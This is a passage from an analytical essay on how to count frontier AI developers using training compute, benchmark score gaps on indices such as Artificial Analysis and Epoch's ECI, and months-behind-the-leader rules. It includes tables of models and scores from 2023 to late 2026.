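*Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) resolved "Yes" on 6 September 2023, the day the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates released Falcon 180B. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 18 percent of GPT-4's training compute. If Falcon 180B was the reason for the resolution, which seems likely, the resolution is also consistent with a cutoff of one tenth of the largest training run.

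Microsoft fits a cutoff of one tenth less well. Its largest well-known language model in April 2023 was Megatron-Turing NLG, which it built with NVIDIA. The model had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, so training took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 percent of GPT-4's training compute. Either the cutoff was lower than a tenth, or Microsoft was listed for something other than its own published models, perhaps its partnership with OpenAI.

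If d = 1, about four developers qualify on Epoch's figures for the end of 2025. Grok 4 sets the cutoff at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI and OpenAI pass, and Anthropic passes on a speculative estimate. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra is right at the cutoff, and its newer models have no estimates. If d = 1.5, the cutoff is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP and at least nine developers pass. The forecast of six falls between these totals. Forecasters may have given some weight to Meta and to Chinese developers whose compute was uncertain, or used their own idea of a frontier lab.

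In June 2025, *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026* counted companies by their access to computing hardware instead of their completed training runs. It named five that had enough hardware for frontier training and were trying to build artificial general intelligence: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. It put the cost of a frontier training system at $5–7 billion in 2024 and $7–11 billion in 2025, which makes entry difficult for a company without an impressive record.

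Counting developers by their access to compute keeps them in the count while they prepare their next model. Meta, for example, counts even though it had not released Behemoth. But access must be measured by the compute a developer can use, rather than the compute it owns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories receive. A company with enough chips may also choose not to make a large run, so a count based on access shows which companies could train a frontier model, whether or not they have done so.

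## Benchmark scores measured against the leading model

A score-based rule is based on how well a model performs rather than how much compute went into it. Performance is closer to what most people mean by "frontier", but scores depend on the tests and how people run them, and both change often.

### How many results become one score

The Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a weighted average of test scores. Version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. One of the tests, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 hard questions and a weight of 10 percent, so a model that answers 100 more of them correctly gains one index point. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has the same weight but only 66 tasks, which models carry out by typing commands into a computer, so a model that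 completes six or seven more of them gains about one point.

AA-Briefcase, a test of long business projects with a weight of 15 percent in the index, produces an Elo rating instead of a percentage. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts how often one player beats the other. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25 percent, and another 133 rating points add one point to the index.

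A plain average works only if every model takes the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed for cases where they don't. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by using models that have taken several of them to work out which are harder. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on one test and 40 percent on another, so the other test is harder. If model B has taken only the harder test and scores 60 percent, it belongs above A, even without a result on the easier one. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which has the form:

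expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's index score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose C equals D should score 50% on the benchmark.

The meaning of one ECI point therefore depends on the test. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano has an ECI of 138.8 and solves 8 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and solves 19 percent. Between these two models, one ECI point corresponds to about 3.5 percentage points on FrontierMath. Epoch AI puts the larger gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 at around 8 ECI points.

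Preference ratings use votes instead of marked answers. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), people compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which. The standard formula for turning such votes into ratings is:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

On Arena, a one-point lead raises a model's chance of winning a head-to-head comparison from 50 percent to 50.14 percent, and a 100-point lead raises it to 64 percent. A five-point gap is negligible on Arena but substantial on the other two scales, so a limit chosen for one scale cannot be applied to another.

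Using a single number is reasonable because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order. Large exceptions are still possible. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 69 percent for the leader, GPT-6 Astra, and 67 percent for xAI's Grok 4.6, but on the full index xAI's best model is about 30 points behind the leader.

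Two indices can also rank different developers first. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 61 in July 2026, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of both Fable 5, at 161, and Opus 5, at 159. Anthropic was therefore the leading developer on the Artificial Analysis index, and OpenAI was the leading developer on the ECI.

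### Counting developers within a set number of points

If S is a developer's best score, L is the leading model's score and g is the largest permitted gap, the developer counts when:

S ≥ L − g

The table below applies this to LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which copies its scores from Artificial Analysis. It shows every developer with a model at 30 points or above. LLMBase's ranking of 29 November 2026 covers only models released since 22 September, so the two scores marked with an asterisk come from its ranking of 31 October, which used version 5.0 of the index. For models in both rankings, the update to version 5.0.1 changed scores by at most 0.7 points.

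| Developer | Best model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62.2 | 2.6 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 61.5 | 3.3 |
| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 49.9 | 14.9 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.6 | 18.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max | 42.8 | 22.0 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Grok 4.7 | 35.0* | 29.8 |
| Tencent | Hy4 | 34.6 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | 32.4 | 32.4 |
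| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 31.7* | 33.1 |
| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 31.3 | 33.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 30.7 | 34.1 |

LLMBase's October ranking gives a second set of counts a month earlier, when Google led with Gemini 4 Carbon at 59.4:

| Largest permitted gap | Developers, 31 October | Developers, 29 November |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 3 |
| 10 points | 4 | 3 |
| 15 points | 5 | 4 |
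| 20 points | 5 | 5 |

The November count of three is fairly robust. No developer is between 3.3 and 14.9 points behind the leader, so any limit in that range gives the same count. The count of four at a 15-point limit is much less robust, because Meta qualifies by only a tenth of a point. It also qualifies only with Muse Wonder Full, for which LLMBase lists no speed or value score, perhaps because the model was not generally on sale. The ordinary Muse Wonder scores 43.7, which would exclude Meta even with a 20-point limit.

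In November, Meta dropped out of the 10-point count and Moonshot dropped out of the 15-point count, although their scores had risen slightly, because Anthropic's release of Fable 5.2 had raised the top score by 5.4 points. As with a relative compute threshold, a developer can leave the count because of another developer's release. With a benchmark cutoff, at least, that release is always a model that performs better on the index.

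### The same models on different versions of an index

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, which changes scores even when the models stay the same. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* follows GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 through three versions of the benchmark in about a week of September 2026. The last row of the table adds the two models' scores from LLMBase's October ranking.

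| Index version | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | −5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | −2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |
| 5.0 | 57 | 50 | 7 |

Comparing Astra's 53 on version 4.3 with Fable 5.1's 66 on version 4.1.1 gives a gap of 13 points, but the two models were level on one of these versions and five points apart on the other.

Using a single benchmark version avoids that mistake, but the count still depends on which version is used. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 a day before OpenAI released Astra. Muse Spark scored 48 on version 4.3, five points behind Astra, and 36.4 on version 5.0, more than 20 points behind. A 10-point rule with Astra as the leader therefore includes Meta's model on version 4.3 but excludes it on version 5.0.

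MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) copies Artificial Analysis's scores from 7 June, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4, MiniMax M3 was 6.7 points behind it and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 9.9 behind. Nine days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1 of the index, on which Opus 4.8 scored 56 and the other two models each scored 44. Two developers that had been within 10 points of Opus 4.8 were now 12 points behind it.

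At least eight developers were within 10 points of the leader in the June table, compared with three in November. Some of this drop may reflect a rapid concentration of the industry, but the harder tests in later versions also spread the scores out. The two effects are difficult to separate because few older models have scores on the new version. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of model designs and found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in the gallery that had a page at Artificial Analysis.

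A single count should therefore state the index version as well as the date. For a series covering several years, the ECI is better because Epoch built it to link old tests to new ones.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Counting by percentage points on a single benchmark has a further problem. Suppose four developers have ECI scores of 160, 155, 150 and 145, and take three tests that differ only in difficulty. With a steepness of 0.3, the curve above gives these scores:

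| Developer's ECI | Easy test (D = 135) | Medium test (D = 155) | Hard test (D = 175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 1.1% |
| 155 | 99.8% | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| 150 | 98.9% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| 145 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| Count within 5 percentage points | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The gaps in ability between the developers are the same in all three columns. On the easy test, the leader's score is too close to the maximum to show its advantage, so every developer appears to be at the frontier. The hard test also makes every developer appear to be at the frontier, because all the scores are close to the minimum.

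The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on which the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. A rule that counts developers within five percentage points of the leading model would have counted every developer whose model could attempt the games. At the top of the scale, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. The corrected Tier 4 set has only 43 problems, so a five-point gap is about two problems.

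One partial remedy is to compare error rates. A model that scores 98 percent makes two mistakes per hundred answers, and one that scores 93 percent makes seven, which is a large difference. But when scores are near the maximum, many of the remaining mistakes may be faults in the test. Replacing the test is usually better, as Artificial Analysis did when it dropped GPQA Diamond from version 4.2. SemiAnalysis describes an earlier case in which OpenAI's o1 made existing tests too easy in late 2024, and harder replacements reset the measured gap between open and closed models.

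### The test setup

The largest published gap between a single model's scores on the same benchmark is probably GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports two scores for the model, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes a model the task and carries out its actions. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models from different developers, and 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A rival that scored 55 percent with the standard harness would be about eight points behind the lower score and about 45 points behind the higher one.

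OpenAI announced the 99.9 percent score, which fairly describes what Astra can do with OpenAI's tools. But a count has to compare developers under the same conditions, so 62.7 percent is the right figure to use.

Effort settings, which control how long a model works before it answers, have a similar effect. On version 5.0.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 25.6 at its lowest setting and 54.7 at its highest. The setting can also change the order of the leaders. Anthropic leads OpenAI and Google when their models run at their highest settings, but at "medium", Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 58.4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 57.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 56.3. Comparing the highest settings seems fairer because each developer decides what "medium" means, though it favours developers whose models can use a lot of computation on each answer. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1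 produced 11 times as much text at its highest setting as at its lowest, and scored eight points higher on version 4.1.1.

Some scores come from more than one model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* explains that when a request triggers one of Fable 5's safety filters, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Artificial Analysis found happened in about 8 percent of cases. This doesn't affect a count of developers, because Anthropic made both models, but it would if a company passed difficult requests to another developer's model.

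### Ties, contaminated tests and missing scores

Small gaps can be due to chance, because a different selection of similar tasks would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error of a test with n tasks is roughly √(0.25/n) at most, which is 6.2 percentage points for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. Weighting and combining these limits for every test in version 5.0.1 except AA-Briefcase gives a standard error of up to about 1.5 index points. Part of this error cancels out when comparing two models, because all the models take the same tasks. Even so, OpenAI's lead of 0.7 points over Google could easily be due to chance, and so could the 0.1 points by which Meta passes the 15-point limit.

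Reporting a borderline developer as borderline is better than including or excluding it based on the first decimal place of its score. Another option is to include every developer whose confidence interval reaches the cutoff, but this makes it easier to qualify with a noisy score than with a precise one.

Contamination is harder to correct for. If a test's questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then do well partly from memory. This can raise a lagging developer's score enough to bring it within the limit, or raise the leader's score enough to push others out.

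Keeping questions or answers private reduces the problem. According to TRT Haber, tests with private material made up 20 percent of the index in version 4.1, 40 percent in version 4.2 and 45 percent in version 4.3. Developers that lost ground in later versions may have lost an advantage from familiar questions, or their models may have found the new tests harder. We can't tell which from the index totals alone.

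A developer can also be missing because nobody has tested its best model. LLMBase's October ranking includes many models without a score, such as Amazon's Nova 2.0 Omni. As with missing compute estimates, it is better to list such developers separately.

### Fixed capability bars

Another method is to choose a fixed level of performance and count every developer that has reached it, rather than measure each developer's distance from the leader. At the end of 2024, the software developer Simon Willison counted 18 organizations with at least one model ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, and 70 such models in total, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*. A year earlier, he had been unsure whether anyone would soon match OpenAI.

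The figure is now only of historical interest, because GPT-4's level is far below the frontier. Even then, the list was broader than most people's idea of a frontier developer. It included Princeton University, for example, whose entry was a small Google model with further training.

As long as the scale stays the same, this cumulative count can't fall, because an organization that has passed the bar stays in. A rising count therefore shows that a certain level of ability is spreading, but it is weak evidence about whether the leaders have more competition. The number of organizations above GPT-4's level could double while a single company pulled away from all of them.

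An index's scale can change. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six laboratories above 50 points on its index. In November, on version 5.0.1, only three were above 50, with Meta just below at 49.9. The number fell because 50 points had become harder to reach, even though several developers had released better models. To keep the threshold fixed, whoever is counting has to tie it to a named model or a particular set of tasks rather than to a round number on a changing index.

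A fixed score threshold, like a fixed compute threshold, is most useful when the level itself matters, for example if models above it can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack. The threshold should then be a score on a test of that ability, because a general index can rise through improvements in unrelated areas.

### Matching the leader through distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can use it to make a smaller version of its own model, which raises no question about who should count. It is harder to decide whether to count a company whose benchmark scores come close to the leader's because it trained on the leader's answers. Anthropic is concerned enough about this that one of Fable 5's filters covers requests related to distillation.

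The compute-based test that EU guidelines use for modified models would not help here. If a company trains a new model on 10 billion tokens of answers from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating those answers takes about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. That is 0.02 percent of a 10^25 FLOP training run, yet the answers could account for much of the new model's ability.

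Whether to count a company that relied mainly on distillation depends on the purpose of the count, as it does for companies that modify another developer's model. If five developers are within the permitted gap and two got there mainly by distillation, five control models at that level but perhaps only three could have reached it independently. Someone who wants to know how much progress would continue if the leader stopped releasing models should use the smaller number.

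For most other purposes the company should count. Its customers get a model of the same quality, and the model can do the same harm. An exclusion would also be very hard to apply consistently, since developers rarely disclose their training data and accusations of distillation often come from competitors. There is no clear line to draw either, because the web now contains a lot of text written by AI models, and a new model may learn from its rivals' outputs even if its developer never meant to copy them.

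A model trained on another model's answers may do better on familiar kinds of tasks than on new ones, and its benchmark scores would then overstate how close it is to the leader. The best check is a recent private test. If the developer's model stays within the permitted gap on that test, there is no reason to exclude the developer under a score-based rule. A note that the developer has acknowledged using another company's outputs would still help readers who are counting independent developers.

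## Months behind the leading model

Most people can understand a limit of twelve months more easily than one of ten index points, which means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. Two prominent definitions of frontier AI use twelve months.

### Two definitions with a twelve-month limit

The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organizations could contribute to its work.

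Brundage and colleagues count general-purpose AI as frontier if it is "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across a wide range of tests of general ability. They consider this similar to the Forum's definition, except mainly that theirs covers systems, meaning models together with the software around them. They also treat a company as a developer if it significantly extends another company's model by training it further or adding major features such as tool use. A company could therefore become a frontier developer without training a model.

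The two definitions also differ in smaller ways. A model that only equals last year's best meets Brundage and colleagues' definition but not the Forum's. The Forum compares a model with widely deployed rivals, while Brundage and colleagues don't say whether the state of the art includes models that few people can use. A model with mediocre general scores but unusual skill at something like cyberattacks might qualify under the Forum's definition, because that definition includes high-risk assessments. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would miss such a model, and suggest that separate thresholds for particular risks could cover it.

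Neither definition specifies how to classify a model that is better than last year's best at coding but worse at science. A capability index resolves this by combining the results into one score, but the number of developers counted then depends on the index used.

### Finding the cutoff

Let B(t) be the highest score that any model had reached by date t, and let S be a developer's best score so far. With a limit of L months, the developer counts at date t when:

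S ≥ B(t − L)

The count includes every developer that has at least equalled the best score that existed L months earlier. In the Forum's version, the developer must exceed that score, and only scores from widely deployed models are considered when setting it.

The same calculation gives each developer a lag, the time since the field's best score first exceeded the developer's own. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* shows this lag as the horizontal distance between two lines on a chart of best scores over time. The lines can represent two companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or two groups, such as open and closed models.

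The table below applies the procedure to 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That model scored 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The other scores come from data Epoch AI downloaded two days earlier, so they leave out models from the first days of September, such as Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.

| Developer | Best scored model | Score | Date the field's best score exceeded it | Lag (months) |
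|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | Not yet | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 5 March 2026 | 6.0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.12 | 5 March 2026 | 6.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.42 | 5 March 2026 | 6.0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.15 | 5 February 2026 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.18 | 5 February 2026 | 6.9 |
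| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 5 February 2026 | 6.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.02 | 18 November 2025 | 9.5 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 150.17 | 7 October 2025 | 10.9 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 147.76 | 7 August 2025 | 12.9 |

The cutoffs and counts are:

| Limit | Best model at the earlier date | Cutoff | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 10 |
| 6 months | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.22 | 5 |
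| 3 months | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 2 |

Both published definitions give ten developers on this index, because no developer's best model has exactly the same score as GPT-5. That is many more than the handful most people mean by "frontier developers", and the ten include Thinking Machines, whose best model scores barely above the cutoff.

The leader's current score doesn't affect any of these cutoffs, which is an advantage over a score-gap rule. With an eight-point limit, a score-gap rule would have cut the count from eight developers on 2 September to two the next day, because Astra raised the top score by about 4.5 points. Under a twelve-month rule, Astra's score doesn't become the cutoff until September 2027, so the other developers have a year to match it.

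A time limit also makes a separate recency window mostly unnecessary. As long as the field keeps improving, an organization that stops releasing models drops out once the best score from L months ago exceeds its own.

### How firm the counts are

xAI misses the six-month count by 0.07 points, which is far too little to mean anything. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Grok 4.6 runs from 154.5 to 158.3. The intervals for Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta also contain the six-month cutoff, so the data clearly places only OpenAI and Anthropic above it and leaves six developers undecided.

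The twelve-month count is more certain. Nine developers score above 150 even at the lower end of their intervals, and only Thinking Machines and MiniMax are in doubt. The cutoff has no interval because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so uncertainty about how other models compare with GPT-5 appears in those models' scores.

Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new results for one model can change the scores of others that nobody has retested. Between its May and September 2026 data, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.63 to 154.61 and GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 155.89 to 156.22, which reversed their order. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro's May score as the six-month cutoff would remove Alibaba from the September count, while using GPT-5.3 Codex's May score would add xAI. Both counts would be invalid because they mix two editions of the index.

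Revised scores can also change the recorded date when a developer matched an earlier model. In the May data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5. In the September data it scored 150.85, which means Z.ai had matched GPT-5 in April.

### When the cutoff jumps

The best score stays the same until a model beats it, so the cutoff moves in steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.55, on 5 March 2026. When that release became six months old on 5 September, the six-month cutoff rose from 156.22 to 158.55. Moonshot, Google and Alibaba all fell below it, so on these scores the count went from five developers to two in two days.

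The way the six-month limit is measured can change the count. Six calendar months before 3 September is 3 March, but 26 weeks before is 5 March. Someone who measured the limit in weeks would have counted two developers on 3 September instead of five.

The twelve-month cutoff also rises in steps, but the next steps affect fewer developers. If nobody had released a better model in the meantime, Thinking Machines would have left the count on 7 October, when the cutoff rose to GPT-5 Pro's score, and Z.ai on 18 November, when it rose to Gemini 3 Pro's.

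Using a trend line removes the jumps. Epoch's line through the record-setting models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year, or about 0.04 points a day. With cutoffs taken from this line, the count is nine developers at twelve months and two at six months, on both 3 and 5 September. The line is stricter than the actual best score because it runs through the records as they are set and keeps rising between them, while the best score stays flat until the next record. Kimi K3 is about 6.7 months behind when measured by the line, instead of 6.0.

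The disadvantage is that the cutoff is no longer a real model's score, so a reader can't check it by comparing two products. For a public count, it is simpler to keep the actual best score and repeat the calculation for several nearby dates. The six-month result for early September is then "two to five developers", since either number alone would hide how much the count depends on the date.

### Converting points into months

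If the best score rises at a steady speed, then:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

A developer's lag in months can shrink even if its gap in points stays the same, because the lag also depends on how fast the leader improves. If the leader gains 8 points a year, a developer 7.5 points behind is about 11 months behind. If the leader gains 15 points a year, the same gap is 6 months. These speeds are realistic. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has grown 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, so a current speed of 15 points a year implies an earlier speed of about 8.

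A twelve-month limit allows a larger gap in points when progress is fast than when it is slow. Brundage and colleagues see this as a weakness of time thresholds, because a slowdown in scores could leave very few systems above the cutoff.

Something like this happened in the first year after GPT-4. On 14 March 2024, exactly a year after its release, the twelve-month cutoff was GPT-4's score of 126.19, and the best score was 126.51, for Claude 3 Opus. A developer could therefore trail the leader by only 0.3 points and still qualify, compared with 17 points in September 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, and OpenAI's qualifying model was GPT-4 itself. Google's best scored model at the time, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was more than nine points lower, although its larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra has no score in this data.

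The permitted gap may keep growing. Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, puts the best ECI score at 174 in November 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5.2. Under a twelve-month rule, the cutoff at the end of that month would be Gemini 3 Pro's score of about 153, a gap of around 21 points, though the two scores come from different editions of the index. According to Globaia, METR, an independent evaluator, found that the yearly gain of Anthropic's models had risen from about 15 points to about 29. At the faster rate, a gap of 7.5 points equals only about three months. METR's figures include unreleased models and use Anthropic's own version of the index, so they may not apply to the public frontier.

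The formula is useful for averages but not for borderline cases. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the leader on 2 September and 9.7 points behind on 3 September. At 14 points a year, the formula gives lags of 4.4 and 8.3 months. The step-by-step procedure gives 6.0 months on both days, because it depends on when another model first exceeded Kimi K3's score and ignores how much the leading score has risen since.

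### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most published measurements of lag compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, between January and May 2026. The average was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, according to its *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*.

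Epoch calculates the four-month lag separately from the eight-point gap, by averaging the time lag day by day. Converting the gap into time at 14 points a year would give a longer lag of about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also differ by about eight points, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Anyone who needs a lag should therefore use the measured one rather than derive it from the gap.

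Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on those with private data, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for well-known tests. Epoch sees some evidence of this tuning and warns that its index may therefore understate the gap. On these estimates, a twelve-month limit would include the leading open-weight developers on either kind of test, but a six-month limit could include them only on public ones.

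The measured lag of a single model depends on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* measures lags on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The table compares three of its results with the lags at release calculated from Epoch's September data.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag on Artificial Analysis index | Lag on ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
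| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

DeepSeek had almost caught up on the Artificial Analysis index by April 2026, but it had fallen further behind on the ECI. The indices use different tests, so it is hard to say which is right, but anyone using one of them to count frontier developers should at least check the other.

The indexes also disagree about closed models. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that in August, Grok 4.6 was essentially level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index and just behind Claude Fable 5, which was then two months old. On the ECI, Grok 4.6 was about five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol and more than six months behind the frontier. xAI would therefore have met a three-month limit on the Artificial Analysis index but missed a six-month limit on the ECI.

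A model's lag is shorter at release than on a later count date. GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind when Z.ai released it and 9.5 months behind by 3 September, because Z.ai still had no model with a better score. The lag at release shows how quickly a developer can follow the leader, but the count has to use the lag on the count date.

A group's average lag can't replace a lag for each developer. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an average of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, longer than the average for open-weight models over much of the same period. The groups overlap, but the open-weight one also includes American models such as Meta's Llama. Both averages track the best model in the group at the time, so they don't show how many of the others would meet a cutoff.

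A count concerned with cyberattacks could use Epoch's separate Cyber ECI, which includes many security benchmarks missing from the general index. A developer could be a year behind in general ability but much closer in hacking, or the other way round.

### Restricted and shelved models

Some of the most capable models never reach the public. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Whether such models advance the frontier depends on how the frontier is defined.

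Under the Forum's definition, only widely deployed models can raise the cutoff. A developer can still qualify with a restricted model, because the model being assessed doesn't have to be deployed. Under the definition from Brundage and colleagues, a restricted model could raise the cutoff for every developer if it counts as part of the state of the art. That reading would fit their wider proposal, in which auditors would examine models that companies use only internally.

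Suppose a company had finished a model that scored 165 in February 2026 and kept it secret. If the model counted, the six-month cutoff on 3 September would have been 165 instead of 156.22. At most two developers would have passed, OpenAI and the company with the secret model, and nobody outside that company could have calculated the result. Similarly, Tech Jack Solutions says open-weight models may lag by more than the measured four months because closed developers hold back some of their best work.

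Restricted models are also hard to place on a public index. Epoch AI gives a model a general score only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and its September data has no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculates scores with its own version of the index, but uses mostly internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

The Forum's approach is better for a public count. Only widely available models should set the cutoff, but a restricted model should be able to qualify its developer if outsiders have tested it. This may make the count slightly too generous, because the true frontier could be further ahead than the public one. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would not affect OpenAI's place in the count, since OpenAI already qualifies with GPT-6 Astra. But if GPT-6.1 Astra is better than any public model, withholding it makes it easier for other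 developers to stay within twelve months of the leading public model.

Counting from when a model was "widely deployed" still requires choosing a date. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers over the following days. The twelve months could start on either date, and even a few days can change a count. The gap is sometimes much longer. Epoch's data dates o3's publication to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025 with a slightly lower score than o3, it was 6.7 months behind by o3's release date and 10.5 months behind by its publication date. The second figure assumes that the version of o3 OpenAI announced was as good as the one it released.

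## How the count and its trend change with the definition

A trend in the number of frontier developers means little unless the count applies the same rule to the same organizations at every date. The comparison below covers 17 organizations. Twelve are the developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The other five are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Thinking Machines, whose best models were within 20 points of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in September 2026.

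The count is by parent company, so xAI stays in the count after SpaceX bought it, and Zhipu and Z.ai are one developer. A developer qualifies with the best model it has released so far, however old that model is. Models are dated by release, except for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google announced it in December 2023 and released it two months later, but Kumar and Manning treat it as a 2023 model, and the table does too.

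### Six rules at four dates

| Rule | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above 10^25 FLOP | 2–3 | 10–11 | 11–13 | 11–14 |
| At or above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 2–3 | Not measurable |
| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 3 | 12 | 2–4 | Not measurable |
| Within 10 ECI points of the leader | 1+ | 1–2+ | 6–7+ | 2–4 |
| Within 12 months of the leader | No cutoff | 4+ | 8+ | 9–10 |
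| Within 6 months of the leader | 1 | 3+ | 3–4 | 4–6 |

A range means that at least one developer can't be placed clearly above or below the cutoff. For compute, this happens when a developer is within 5 percent of the cutoff, or is above it only on an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. For scores, it happens when a developer is within half a point of the cutoff, although most scores are uncertain by more than that. A plus sign marks a minimum, because other developers may also qualify.

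The compute figures come from Epoch AI's 2026 table where available, and otherwise from the mid-2025 list. The score limit of 10 points equals about eight and a half months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year, so that row falls between the two time limits.

Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, the number of developers above 10^25 FLOP rose slightly, while the number within one order of magnitude of the largest training run fell by at least two thirds. Over the following eight months, the number within 10 points fell, while the number within 12 months rose. Whether the frontier is becoming more crowded among these 17 companies therefore depends on the definition.

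The count also depends on which companies are considered. A list made with hindsight leaves out some that were once close to the frontier. Microsoft is not on the list, for example, although its Phi-4 model would have met the 12-month rule at the end of 2024.

### The fixed thresholds

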